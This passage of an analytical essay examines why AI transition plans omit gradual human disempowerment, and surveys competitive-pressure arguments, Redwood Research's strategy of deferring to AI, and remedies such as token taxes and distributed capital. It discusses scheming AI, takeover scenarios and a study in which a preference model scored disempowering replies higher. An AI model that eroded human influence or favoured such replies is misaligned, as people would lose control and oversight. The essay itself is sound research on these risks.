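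There is a little experimental evidence on delegation. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group must reach a common target, such as a total sum of contributions, or risk a loss. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes behavioural experiments in which groups succeeded significantly more often when participants chose a ready-made agent to play for them or programmed one themselves. The paper also warns that high inequality may discourage people from adopting AI delegates even where they would help most. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) agrees that delegates can increase cooperation, but notes that delegation can disrupt the awareness of one another's actions that people use to coordinate and infer intentions. It cites a review of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a small subset of which involved structured delegation of decisions.

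These results only slightly favour the optimistic answer. The successful agents were constrained, and a player who picks one in advance may cooperate more just because the agent cannot change strategy partway through. That would be an effect of commitment, and would provide little evidence about the effect of intelligence. A superhuman diplomat could be better both at keeping a treaty and at finding its loopholes.

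AI could help most with verification, but this is also where Davidson's attempt at the opposing case is most persuasive. Suppose two countries want their AI systems to guarantee an agreement. The first country's AI must inspect the second's training data and code to make sure nothing is faked or hidden. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass on what it learns, and nobody has verified that AI yet either. *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists similar obstacles, including that developers can copy and modify a model and run training in secret, and that no global authority can enforce an agreement. Inspecting hardware avoids some of these problems, since an inspector can confirm that a building's chips are switched off without reading any code. However, it would not show how much authority people had over the systems that were running.

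Other obstacles are older than AI. Davidson mentions the Israeli-Palestinian and Russia-Ukraine conflicts, in which one side may refuse a deal that looks good for both because it thinks the other has behaved unforgivably. Cleverer negotiators could draft better terms, but the people they represent would still have to want a deal.

### What companies are doing now

What firms do now is relevant to the first two premises, but so far it does little to settle them. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, report on an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property. The companies mostly used generative AI to speed up near-routine tasks, to predict what experts in various fields would have said, or to help beginners do unfamiliar work. Where they introduced it, people did less of the work themselves and more supervising.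 Some customer service staff, for example, now monitor a bot's conversations with customers instead of holding their own. Armstrong and Shah compare this with machinists who stopped operating a mill by hand and began overseeing a computer-controlled one.

A supervisor can still have a great deal of control, as a nuclear plant operator does, or can spend the job on tedious checking. Armstrong and Shah found both kinds of work emerging, with no consistent effect on the skills workers needed. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an August position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking for their approval, and that prolonged automation may erode the skills supervisors need. If they are right, moving staff into supervision could be a step toward replacing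 them.

The companies differed considerably in how they used AI, and Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have substantial discretion over what it does to jobs. This is evidence against the idea that competition already dictates the outcome, but only weak evidence against the longer-term claim. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition can constrain what happens on a large scale even while everyone is free, for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. Armstrong and Shah's study, which Google partly funded, covers large employers early in their use of AI. To test the second premise, researchers would have to follow such companies for years and see whether those that kept people in charge lost customers to those that did not.

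Google DeepMind is under more pressure to automate than most of these employers. In October 2026 it said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A lab in a race would have good reason to drop human steering if it only slowed the work, so people there probably still help more than they hinder. But the figure doesn't show how much they contributed to each change, and a developer who typed one sentence of instructions might count the same as one who rewrote half the code. The need for people may also be changing quickly. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors,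 a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

People who work under competitive pressure have given the clearest testimony about it. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They want the option of slowing down but do not call for anyone to do so yet.

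Two signatories' comments match parts of the repeated game. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters because a government or lab willing to cooperate if others do needs to know that they will. Schulman would also like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

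The letter is good evidence that people inside the labs feel unable to slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that they are unable to, because blaming rivals gives a company a convenient excuse for its own pace. The letter also concerns the speed of AI research, and contains no request about which roles people should keep in firms, courts or armies.

### No unilateral plan, no single agreement, or no plan at all

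The claim that no single plan can prevent gradual disempowerment could mean three things, some much better supported by the arguments than others.

The claim that no single plan can answer competitive pressure may mean that no unilateral plan works. This is largely right when keeping people in charge is a serious disadvantage and rivals are close behind, as in company A's competition with company B, or when an army waits for human approval while its enemy does not. It is wrong for less demanding measures such as C's twice-yearly review by a human director, which a company could adopt alone without losing much. An actor with a comfortable lead could also give up more than its rivals could, and a country with a large market can impose its rules on foreign firms that want to sell there.

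A stronger version of the claim is that no single agreement works. The arguments support this only for agreements that cover one level. If every AI lab promised to develop systems more slowly, a government could still use existing ones to replace officials who might disobey it. An agreement to limit chips reaches further, because firms, armies and media companies all need them, but it protects people only while the limit lasts and only from systems that the limit rules out. One plan could still meet the objection to narrow coverage by combining several agreements that cover different levels.

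The arguments from competitive pressure don't establish that no plan can work, and even Kulveit and colleagues don't believe that. For every plan to fail, cheating would have to go undetected, or a lead become decisive, in nearly every important competition, and regulation would have to fail even where governments now enforce costly rules on whole industries. The case for pessimism is strongest for competition between states, where no higher authority can enforce a promise and a decisive lead would end the repeated game. Two states are much more likely to keep an agreement if they reach it before either can win outright.

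## Why plan writers leave gradual disempowerment out

If an agreement between rivals has its best chance before either can win outright, plan writers have a reason to deal with gradual disempowerment early. Most of them don't, and several have explained why. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, lists four arguments against treating the problem as pressing: AI may solve it once people have avoided the other dangers, it may be unlikely to end in an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, and the outcome may not be a catastrophe at all. The organisation says it is very uncertain about the likelihood. Its website lists power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration under "core problems" and gradual disempowerment under "emerging priorities".

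### Whether it is too unlikely to matter

One basis for the priority argument is Tom Davidson's guess, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that the disempowerment of everyone despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Someone with limited time who accepts that guess would work on those two dangers first.

One commenter's estimates in a 2025 forum debate about Kulveit and colleagues' paper seem to contradict this. The commenter put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme power concentration, with a loss of democracy, at roughly 40%, and the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at only about 10%, after allowing for safeguards.

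These figures measure different things. Davidson's ratio is about futures in which alignment worked and still no human stayed in charge. The commenter's percentage also includes futures in which a few people rule everyone else. One person could hold both views. If power concentration has probability *p*, the disempowerment of everyone has probability *p*/10, and together they make up the 40%, then

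*p* + *p*/10 = 0.40, so *p* ≈ 0.36

and less than 4% is left for the disempowerment of everyone. Nobody has a good way of dividing the total. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes power concentration from a "power shift", in which many actors still hold power but none of them is human, and leaves open how likely each is.

A plan meant to keep humanity as a whole in control should use Davidson's figure, but one meant to preserve ordinary citizens' influence should count nearly all of the 40%. Davidson's guess therefore justifies leaving gradual disempowerment out of a plan that deals with power concentration instead, as *AI 2040* tries to. It is a weaker justification for Bowman and for Scher and colleagues, who give little or no space to either problem.

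In 2020, researchers in AI safety and governance rated a slow failure about as likely as a sudden one. That August, 75 of them answered the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Supposing that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, they estimated how likely each of five scenarios was. One was the slow failure from the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, and another was a quick takeover by a single hostile superintelligence. The median estimates for all five were between 10% and 12.5%, although the superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others.

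These numbers are weak because the respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 and their answers varied widely. Christiano's scenario involves AI with the wrong goals, which Davidson would count as misalignment, so the survey does not contradict Davidson's guess. But it does suggest that slow failures were getting less attention in 2020 for some reason other than seeming unlikely.

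One of the 2025 paper's authors told Davidson that the comparison set too high a bar, because a risk need only be plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed and qualified the claim. The current division of effort supports the objection. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks. It gives no figure for gradual disempowerment. If effort followed Davidson's ratio, and work on each problem were equally useful, about 100 people would be working on gradual disempowerment. Plan writers could also add a page about who makes decisions after alignment with very little effort, since a plan does not have to divide up a research budget.

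The comparison also treats the two risks as competing priorities, though gradual disempowerment may make misalignment more dangerous. A commenter on Davidson's notes observed that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic. One of the paper's authors agreed, pointing out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. An AI-run state that didn't need its citizens would have less reason to spare them. So a plan that kept people necessary for longer would also reduce the damage if its alignment work failed.

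### Whether it can wait

Davidson's other main argument, about order, is that by the time a takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to stop, and powerful AI systems or people will be pushing to complete it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the related point in a September 2025 talk at the University of Texas at Austin that by the time AI systems are able to disempower humanity, people must have got the systems' motivations right on the first try, because they may not get to correct a mistake.

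By contrast, Davidson expects people to understand gradual disempowerment much better once it has begun, and to have powerful AI to help them respond. If everyone were heading for absolute disempowerment, they would also have a very strong incentive to prevent it. Davidson concludes that most of the work can wait until the problem appears.

People have dealt with some slow harms after noticing them. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals responsible. The thinning ozone had not weakened the governments that had to act. Gradual disempowerment is different because people would be losing the votes, strikes and taxes they would use to respond to it.

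Waiting is rational if people can notice the problem and respond before they lose the means to do so:

year people notice + years they need to respond ≤ year their leverage runs out

Suppose AI begins to replace people across a country's economy and government in year 0. The dates below are invented.

| Situation | People notice | Time they need | Response takes effect | Leverage runs out | Result of waiting |
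|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion | Year 6 | 4 years | Year 10 | Year 15 | In time |
| Fast erosion | Year 6 | 4 years | Year 10 | Year 8 | Two years too late |
| Fast erosion, with AI speeding up the response | Year 6 | 1 year | Year 7 | Year 8 | Just in time |
| Fast erosion, with an early warning | Year 3 | 4 years | Year 7 | Year 8 | Just in time |

If the erosion is slow, the country loses nothing by waiting and can act on better information. But if it is fast, the country would have had to start by year 4, two years before most people noticed anything wrong. AI could make waiting work by shortening the response, as Davidson hopes. It could also replace workers and officials sooner, which would bring forward the year in which leverage runs out. And some parts of a response may not speed up much, since legislators have to agree on a law, courts have to hear challenges to it, and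 treaties can take years to negotiate.

The real dates would also affect one another. The public would lose leverage gradually, and once it had lost half, it might need eight years to win a law it could once have won in four. People may also notice the loss late, because wages and public services can both improve at first.

Davidson is right that people facing absolute disempowerment would have a powerful reason to resist, but they would have very little power to do so. Those who still have the power to resist will mostly be comfortable people whose share of influence is shrinking, and they have less reason to use it.

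A clear warning does not always lead to enough action. The commenter who gave the 40% figure mentioned climate change, on which governments have had detailed scientific reports for decades and still do less than the reports call for. Another participant thought the evidence on climate was much less bleak, and many countries have indeed cut their emissions. But the response has still taken far longer than four years from when people first noticed the problem.

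Some agreements are possible only early on. Two states that each have an even chance of leading in AI might both prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to a coin toss for everything. Once one has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Davidson's argument for waiting is much weaker for a bargain of this kind than for measures such as tax rates, which depend on details of an economy nobody has seen.

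### Leaving it to aligned AI

A plan writer may leave gradual disempowerment out because they expect aligned AI to deal with it. That expectation may not justify the omission, even if aligned AI could deal with the problem.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* sets out a detailed strategy for deferring to AI systems, which means having them do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside dangers and making strategic decisions. The proposal is mainly for when developers are in a great hurry, and Redwood Research would much prefer to have more time.

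Developers would hand over to systems only a little more capable than the minimum needed to automate safety research and strategy, because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming. If these systems were aligned and wise enough, they would make their successors more aligned and wiser, and those successors would do the same for the next generation. Redwood Research calls this a "Basin of Good Deference". It tentatively estimates that AI systems with a good start would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month.

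People would stay in charge of long-run decisions about values, such as how the Earth should be governed, so the strategy relies on their still being able to make them when the emergency is over. "Some group of humans", or an institution that people ultimately run, such as part of the US government, would still be able to correct the AI systems. But if that government no longer needed its citizens, the AI could serve it faithfully while the citizens had no say.

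Redwood Research's list of outside dangers includes misaligned AI from other projects, foreign adversaries, terrorism, and AI making it catastrophically hard for people to tell what is true. The list omits a slow loss of human influence, though a wise AI might add it. Redwood Research also assumes much the same pressure as Kulveit and colleagues, since it expects that refusing to defer to AI will become "increasingly uncompetitive". That pressure would presumably apply to ministries and courts as well as AI labs.

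Someone who expects to delegate the problem to AI can reasonably leave the solution out of a plan, but the plan still needs to include the problem, because people have to decide before the handoff what the AI should preserve and for whom. One of the 2025 paper's authors was puzzled that people who otherwise take charge of their own futures seemed content to believe that "the AGI will figure it out for us".

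### Writing about something else

Some plan writers, including DeepMind's researchers and Greenblatt, leave gradual disempowerment out because their subject is narrower. Carlsmith's talk in Austin was about AI systems "going rogue" in "a really recognizably violent, horrible event", and Carlsmith explicitly told the audience that this did not include gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith considered this the version of the alignment problem with the highest stakes, and acknowledged in the talk that AI could cause many other problems.

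A talk or technical paper can reasonably leave out gradual disempowerment if other people are working on it. But if only tens of people are working on a risk, each author who sets it aside may be wrongly assuming that someone else will cover it.

The boundary is also less clear than Carlsmith's description suggests. Carlsmith compared the danger to how chimpanzees lost power to humans, without any single human taking it or humans coordinating to take it. When an audience member objected that people had never risen up against chimpanzees in one event, Carlsmith agreed that the analogy had many limits. The talk also covered AI systems that fight, trade and form coalitions until people "eventually get locked out", which could be quite gradual. A plan that addressed only power-seeking AI might therefore prevent some slow losses of influence, but it would miss those that occur while AI does what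 its operators ask.

Writers might also leave gradual disempowerment out because they have nothing useful to propose. 80,000 Hours thinks it is unclear which measures would help most, and recommends research for now. But the lack of a proven method for aligning superintelligence has not stopped writers from giving alignment most of the space in many plans.

Other plan writers might leave gradual disempowerment out because they would accept the result. 80,000 Hours describes versions that could look like utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society and people flourish. It worries more about people handing over control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse. Accepting a future without human control is a coherent reason not to prevent it, but readers can judge that reason only if the plan states it.

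### Explanations that do not justify the omission

The reasons so far are arguments that people could make in public, and mostly have. Other explanations concern plan writers' motives, and there is much less evidence for them.

Jan Kulveit discusses several reasons why people leave gradual disempowerment out in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a 2025 essay that draws on his conversations about the problem. One is a shell game, in which experts keep passing the hard part to another discipline. For instance, an economist might say that governments will redistribute the income from AI. A political scientist might reply that governments will do this as long as voters are well informed. A media scholar might add that whether voters are well informed depends on who owns the AI companies, which is a question for the economist. Another is a flinch, in which someone begins to see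 where the argument leads and turns to an easier subject.

Both patterns will be familiar to many people who have raised an awkward problem at work, but they are hard to prove. Referring a question to another field is a good answer if that field can deal with it. In the notes, Davidson relies on the state to tax AI's income and on truthful AI to keep the state's leaders from losing power, but argues for each step. Someone who has considered an argument and found it weak may also look just like someone who has flinched. Kulveit is describing his own conversations, and anyone whose argument has met resistance has a reason to look for psychological causes.

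Some testimony suggests that people at AI labs have not thought the problem through. In the debate with Greenblatt, a participant who defended the paper said they had spent two years asking people at the major labs, including founders, how things would go well after AGI. They had heard no plan that went much beyond solving alignment and avoiding an arms race. The reply was that labs don't really have plans, but that careful thinking about such futures is hard to do, hard to check and of doubtful use when so much is uncertain. Those difficulties would explain the gap without assuming that anyone shied away from the problem.

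Employers' incentives are another possible cause. Bowman, Amodei and DeepMind's researchers wrote their plans while working for companies that sell AI or hope to sell much more of it. If the danger is takeover, a company can sell safe AI to every firm and ministry without adding to the danger, but those same sales contribute to the problem if the danger is that firms and ministries stop needing people.

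The affiliations are documented, but there is no direct evidence that they shaped the plans, and some facts count against that explanation. Anthropic staff worked with two of the 2025 paper's authors on the study of disempowerment in conversations with Claude. Scher and colleagues, whose institute wants to halt the development of superintelligence, also left gradual disempowerment out, so an interest in selling AI cannot be the whole explanation.

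A comment on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* suggests an explanation that would fit Scher and colleagues better. The commenter was puzzled that people who discuss the problems that would remain after alignment tend not to support a pause, while supporters of a pause seldom discuss those problems. People who expect misaligned AI to kill everyone may see little point in planning for after alignment. But this is one person's impression, and another commenter replied that they do think about these problems, which are part of why they want preparations for a pause or slowdown.

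The last explanation is that visible crises draw attention away from slow ones. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this might happen in governments that rely on advanced AI. Systems that select information for the attention it attracts favour urgent, emotional issues, even when officials know that a slower problem matters more. Each crisis then takes money and analysts away from prevention, and economists who could forecast slow risks leave because emergencies keep interrupting their work. In the paper's simulation, people's capacity to govern declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt some standard safeguards.

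These numbers follow from the assumptions of a short, single-author workshop paper, not from data on real governments. The paper is also set around 2049, so applying its result to people writing plans today is a further guess. The general idea is plausible without the simulation. If an engineered pathogen escaped, there would be victims, a date and an inquiry into which minister ignored the warnings, but nobody would have held an inquiry when the council in the packing-plant town let its clerks go.

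## What a plan would need in order to protect human influence

Nobody in the town had ever said how much influence residents were supposed to keep, so an inquiry into the loss of the council's clerks would have had no breach to investigate. A transition plan could specify how much influence people should keep in its success criterion. The criterion would have to describe something an outsider could check, and cover both people's present influence and their chance of keeping or regaining it, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as separate quantities.

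### Four kinds of remedy

Kulveit and colleagues describe four kinds of possible remedy: measuring influence, limiting AI's share of it, strengthening people's share, and learning how whole societies stay aligned with the people in them.

To measure influence, a statistics office could publish AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. Kulveit and colleagues would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, how much AI systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. They would use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can understand them. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, already gathers such indicators.

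Most of these figures measure how much people use AI, and heavy use can increase or reduce their control. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who have AI write all their code but are not necessarily disempowered. Conversely, someone given a remote control for the universe with unlabeled buttons has gained very little.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, get closer to the point by asking whose agreement settles a decision. Their report for the research organisation RAND uses the idea of a decisive coalition, a group that can determine the outcome if its members agree. The coalition is minimal if it could not spare any of them. Moon and Boudreaux track how these coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who is in them. A hypothetical council that decides by majority shows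 how the numbers change:

| Arrangement | Minimal decisive coalitions |
|---|---|
| Five councillors | 10 groups of three, all human |
| Three councillors, after the town abolishes two seats | 3 groups of two, all human |
| Three councillors and two AI systems | 10 groups of three, only 1 of them all human |
| Five councillors, with an AI system choosing which proposals they see | 10 groups of four, each including the AI system |

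The last arrangement is the easiest to miss because all five councillors keep their seats and votes. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one AI system or a handful of people, so knowing who is in it helps distinguish gradual disempowerment from power concentration.

Limits on AI's influence could include a tax on AI revenue that pays for human participation in important sectors. A grant from such a tax could have let the packing-plant town keep a few clerks who knew how to decide an application. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, is blunter than the paper about how long limits can last. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), he calls red tape "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

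Conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would follow from each of two choices, could strengthen people's influence. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the town's wells run dry within five years. It might trade at 40 cents in bets conditional on the council granting the plant's licence, and at 10 cents in bets conditional on the council refusing it. The market would cancel all bets on the option the council did not choose. Residents would have an estimate of the risk that did not come from the plant's AI, but the council would still depend on the plant for its budget. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct control is always better, since a direct democracy might be more exposed to harmful changes in culture.

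The study of whole societies is the least developed of the four. Douglas explains that institutions and what citizens want shape each other, and that a healthy democracy needs citizens who want a constitution. A theory of this relationship would have to explain, for example, why the American constitution has not led to a centralised state. Researchers can already run simulations with hundreds of AI agents, and could use them to test whether a proposed set of rules lets a group escape a bad but stable arrangement. The results would be suggestive at best, because AI agents may not behave as citizens do.

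### Taxing AI by the token

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe 10 cents to the government of the customer's country, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

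Sellers would have a reason to under-report tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the reported number against its own records. If that check failed, it would apply a standard charge for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model had generated its answers. Irwin, Wu and Barez acknowledge that neither of the simpler methods is reliable yet. A company could also avoid the tax by running a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Some countries could face retaliation for introducing the tax, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies.

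Even a token tax that worked perfectly would mainly protect government revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez want governments to pass it before AI makes them as independent of their citizens as oil has made some states, but a government that relied on token taxes would be just as independent. The tax would also exempt businesses' own purchases of AI, so the packing plant would probably owe nothing on the systems that replaced its staff.

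American politicians have begun to propose ways of raising and spending such money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from water fees for data centres to public ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taxing AI companies to create a sovereign wealth fund that would pay dividends and fund housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the revenue from a token tax on construction, child care and elder care. These jobs could preserve a little implicit influence that a dividend would not, because workers such as nursery staff can go on strike, which parents would notice.

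### Who could cancel the benefits

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways for governments to distribute money, leaving aside how they raise it. They rank the main proposals by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces the income. Who could cancel each one if citizens had no other leverage also varies with that control.

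| Proposal | What citizens get | Who could cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Nothing directly, since the revenue goes to the state | The legislature; companies could also erode it by under-reporting |
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | Each donor |
| Universal basic income | Cash | The government, by ending the payment or letting prices overtake it |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Returns on capital that the state owns for them | The government, by keeping the returns or selling the assets |
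| Universal basic capital | Shares in their own names, perhaps with votes | The government, by changing property law; managers, by issuing new shares to others |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Shares, and a device that can stop particular machines | Anyone able to seize the machines or disable the switches first |

A government could cancel almost any of these arrangements, but some would be harder to cancel than others. It can stop a cash payment by passing a budget. Taking shares from millions of named owners would require changing property law, which would alarm all other property owners. Shares also pay their owners wherever the company moves, while a state that relies on taxing the company may lose the revenue when it leaves.

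Trammell and Ho include the kill switches as an extreme example of control. Owners could switch off some of the country's machines much as strikers withdraw their labour. If ten million people each held the switch for an equal share of the country's data-centre capacity, and 5% of them used it, 5% of that capacity would shut down. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish, and that devices able to destroy critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if badly implemented.

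More individual control does not always mean more power. Ten million small shareholders may struggle to agree on how to vote, whereas a democratic government with one large fund could tell a company what to do. People who wanted shares could also buy them with a cash income. Trammell and Ho give several reasons the state might provide capital anyway, including that people may save too little and that widespread ownership protects everyone. A person who sells their shares to pay for a holiday gives up only one vote, but if most people did so, even those who kept their shares would be easier to ignore.

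Trammell and Ho also think the fear of cancellation may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country supports elderly and disabled people whose labour employers do not value highly. They explain this as an equilibrium in which taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who stops paying, and say no law of nature prevents it from lasting indefinitely. This is a good reason to doubt that cancellation is certain, but most of today's taxpayers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. An AI-run company that paid most of a country's taxes would have neither reason to maintain the arrangement.

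### Reserving decisions and helping people bargain

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in the coalitions that decide high-stakes matters, including democratic government, military action and critical infrastructure. A legislature could start with the decisions that determine whether people can reverse other decisions, such as how elections work and who commands the police.

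An official who approves everything would technically satisfy this rule. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending overseers cases they ought to reject. If inspectors slip 50 faulty files into a year's work and the official stops only 10, the official's approval gives little protection. A commenter added that an institution can fail even when its overseer succeeds, because managers worry about legal liability or react too slowly. So inspectors would also need to track what happened to the 10 files after the official stopped them.

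Personal AI delegates could help people bargain with institutions. Douglas thinks many dangers would be much weaker if aligned delegates could trade on people's behalf without friction. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs nothing, the people affected by a harm and those who cause it can reach an efficient deal. Suppose the river water is worth $2 million to the packing plant and its loss would cost 3,000 households $900 each, or $2.7 million in total. Delegates could quickly arrange for the households to pay the plant $2.3 million to leave the water alone, which would benefit both sides. If the households owned the right to the water, they could keep it without paying, because the plant would offer at most $2 million for it. So bargaining helps people who already have money or rights, and a plan would have to secure those first.

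### A framework for culture

Sahoo proposes giving citizens' assemblies binding authority over AI's role in culture. A lottery would choose the members, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Sahoo would require developers to get permission before releasing a new kind of cultural AI, because people whose values AI has already changed may not object afterwards. If a company wanted to launch an AI companion, for example, one assembly might worry about lonely users becoming dependent on it and another about grandparents losing their role as advisers. Regulators would turn the assemblies' conclusions into rules, and an international body would coordinate them.

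The assemblies would rely on a Cultural Human Influence Index:

index = *w*ₚπₚ + *w*ₛπₛ + *w*ᵣπᵣ + *w*_dπ_d

The four scores, each from 0 to 1, measure how much of the culture people consume was made by other people (πₚ), how much of its selection people oversee (πₛ), how much of their social time they spend with other people (πᵣ), and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human culture (π_d). The assembly chooses the weights, which add up to 1.

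With equal weights, scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 give an index of 0.80. If human oversight of selection then halves to 0.3 while AI-made culture becomes as diverse as human culture, the index falls only to 0.75. Sahoo avoids hiding a large fall in one score this way by requiring a review whenever any score drops by more than a set amount within a year. But if that amount were 5 percentage points, a score could fall by 4 points a year for a decade without triggering a review. An assembly could catch the decline by also setting a minimum score, provided later assemblies did not lower it. Another weakness, which Sahoo recognises, is that the diversity score can improve because human culture has become more uniform.

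Sahoo also concedes that organised interests could capture the assemblies, and that a community might freely choose more AI in its culture even though this lowers its index. The framework would allow that choice and preserve the means of changing it later. A larger concern is that any body able to forbid new kinds of stories or companions has a great deal of power over what people read and whom they talk to.

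### What researchers have produced since 2025

In May 2025, Douglas published a list of research projects to attract newcomers, and suggested that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. One project was to work out how remedies for different AI risks interfere with each other. For example, Douglas guessed that putting all advanced AI in one national lab would reduce racing but might make a coup easier and leave citizens weaker against the state. Other projects were to study why Norway's oil did not turn it into a rentier state, to describe a good future in enough detail to work backwards from it, and to develop indicators, which was the project Douglas most wished for time to do.

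Measurement has since advanced further than the rest. Douglas and Duvenaud contributed to Sharma and colleagues' study of conversations with Claude. The study also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. Although this model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Users also gave such conversations high ratings. Together, these findings suggest that a plan should not treat user satisfaction as evidence that people are keeping their influence. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition measures followed in April 2026 and Sahoo's index in June. A government that adopted either would still have to collect the data.

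A series of workshops has looked for stable arrangements that would be good for people after AGI. At the first, in July 2025, Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their citizens badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which a world of only two states can settle into an equilibrium that preserves welfare. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, David Duvenaud wrote that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path, and that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* quotes his worry that the event would make it seem that experts had the matter under control.

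The organisers scheduled a second workshop for December 2025 in San Diego and a third for May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced talks at the third by Christiano on "a typical, reasonably-good future" and by Séb Krier on Coasian bargaining at scale. These are the right subjects for writing a criterion, although the talks are still far from a plan.

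### A worked criterion

A plan could define success as follows. Ten years after AI becomes able to do almost all work:

1. People control at least half of all income, meaning that they decide how to use it and nobody can withdraw it against their will.
2. People can reverse at least 90% of consequential decisions by governments and large companies.
3. Reversing such a decision takes no more than two years.
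4. A majority of adults can start the process without permission from an AI system or a small group of people.

The thresholds are only examples, and a real plan would have to justify its own. The second allows a society to bind itself deliberately, as it does when it creates an independent central bank.

A hypothetical country pays every adult $300,000 a year. Nobody is poor, no AI system has seized power, and the country holds regular elections. But AI systems set the payments and the taxes that fund them, and parliament cannot change either. This country would meet the success criteria in most published plans but fail all four parts of the criterion described here, though a government that wanted to pass could manipulate each indicator.

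| Indicator | Result in this country | How someone could game it | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income people control | 5%, from property they own | Count the payments too, which raises it to 60% | Ask who could stop each payment |
| Decisions people can reverse | 15 of the 100 that auditors examined | Add hundreds of trivial decisions to the list | Let outsiders choose the decisions |
| Time needed | Four years for most of the 15, and no known route for the other 85 | Stop the clock when a minister signs the order | Wait until the outcome has changed |
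| Who can start the process | Nobody, without the AI systems' consent | Hold referendums on questions that the AI systems write | Let citizens write the questions |

A government could pass the test by adding trivial decisions to the count. Adding 900 minor decisions that people can easily reverse, such as the colour of park benches, would raise the total from 15 out of 100 to 915 out of 1,000, and the country would pass with 91.5%. Douglas raises the problem that officials may improve an indicator without improving what it stands for, and notes that governments may have reasons to reduce human influence. The auditors should therefore not depend on the government for their appointment or budget.

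Adding the four results into one score would also be a mistake, because generous incomes could then hide the loss of everything else. Sienicki and Sienicki, who compare AI's capabilities with society's capacity to control them, similarly warn that subtracting one from the other makes sense only if both have the same units.

The time needed to reverse a decision depends heavily on how much skill people have left. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, as something that grows with practice and decays with delegation. In the model, people learn more slowly when they have less skill to build on, so removing the AI cannot restore a skill that has vanished. In a simplified version, once people have taken a task back,

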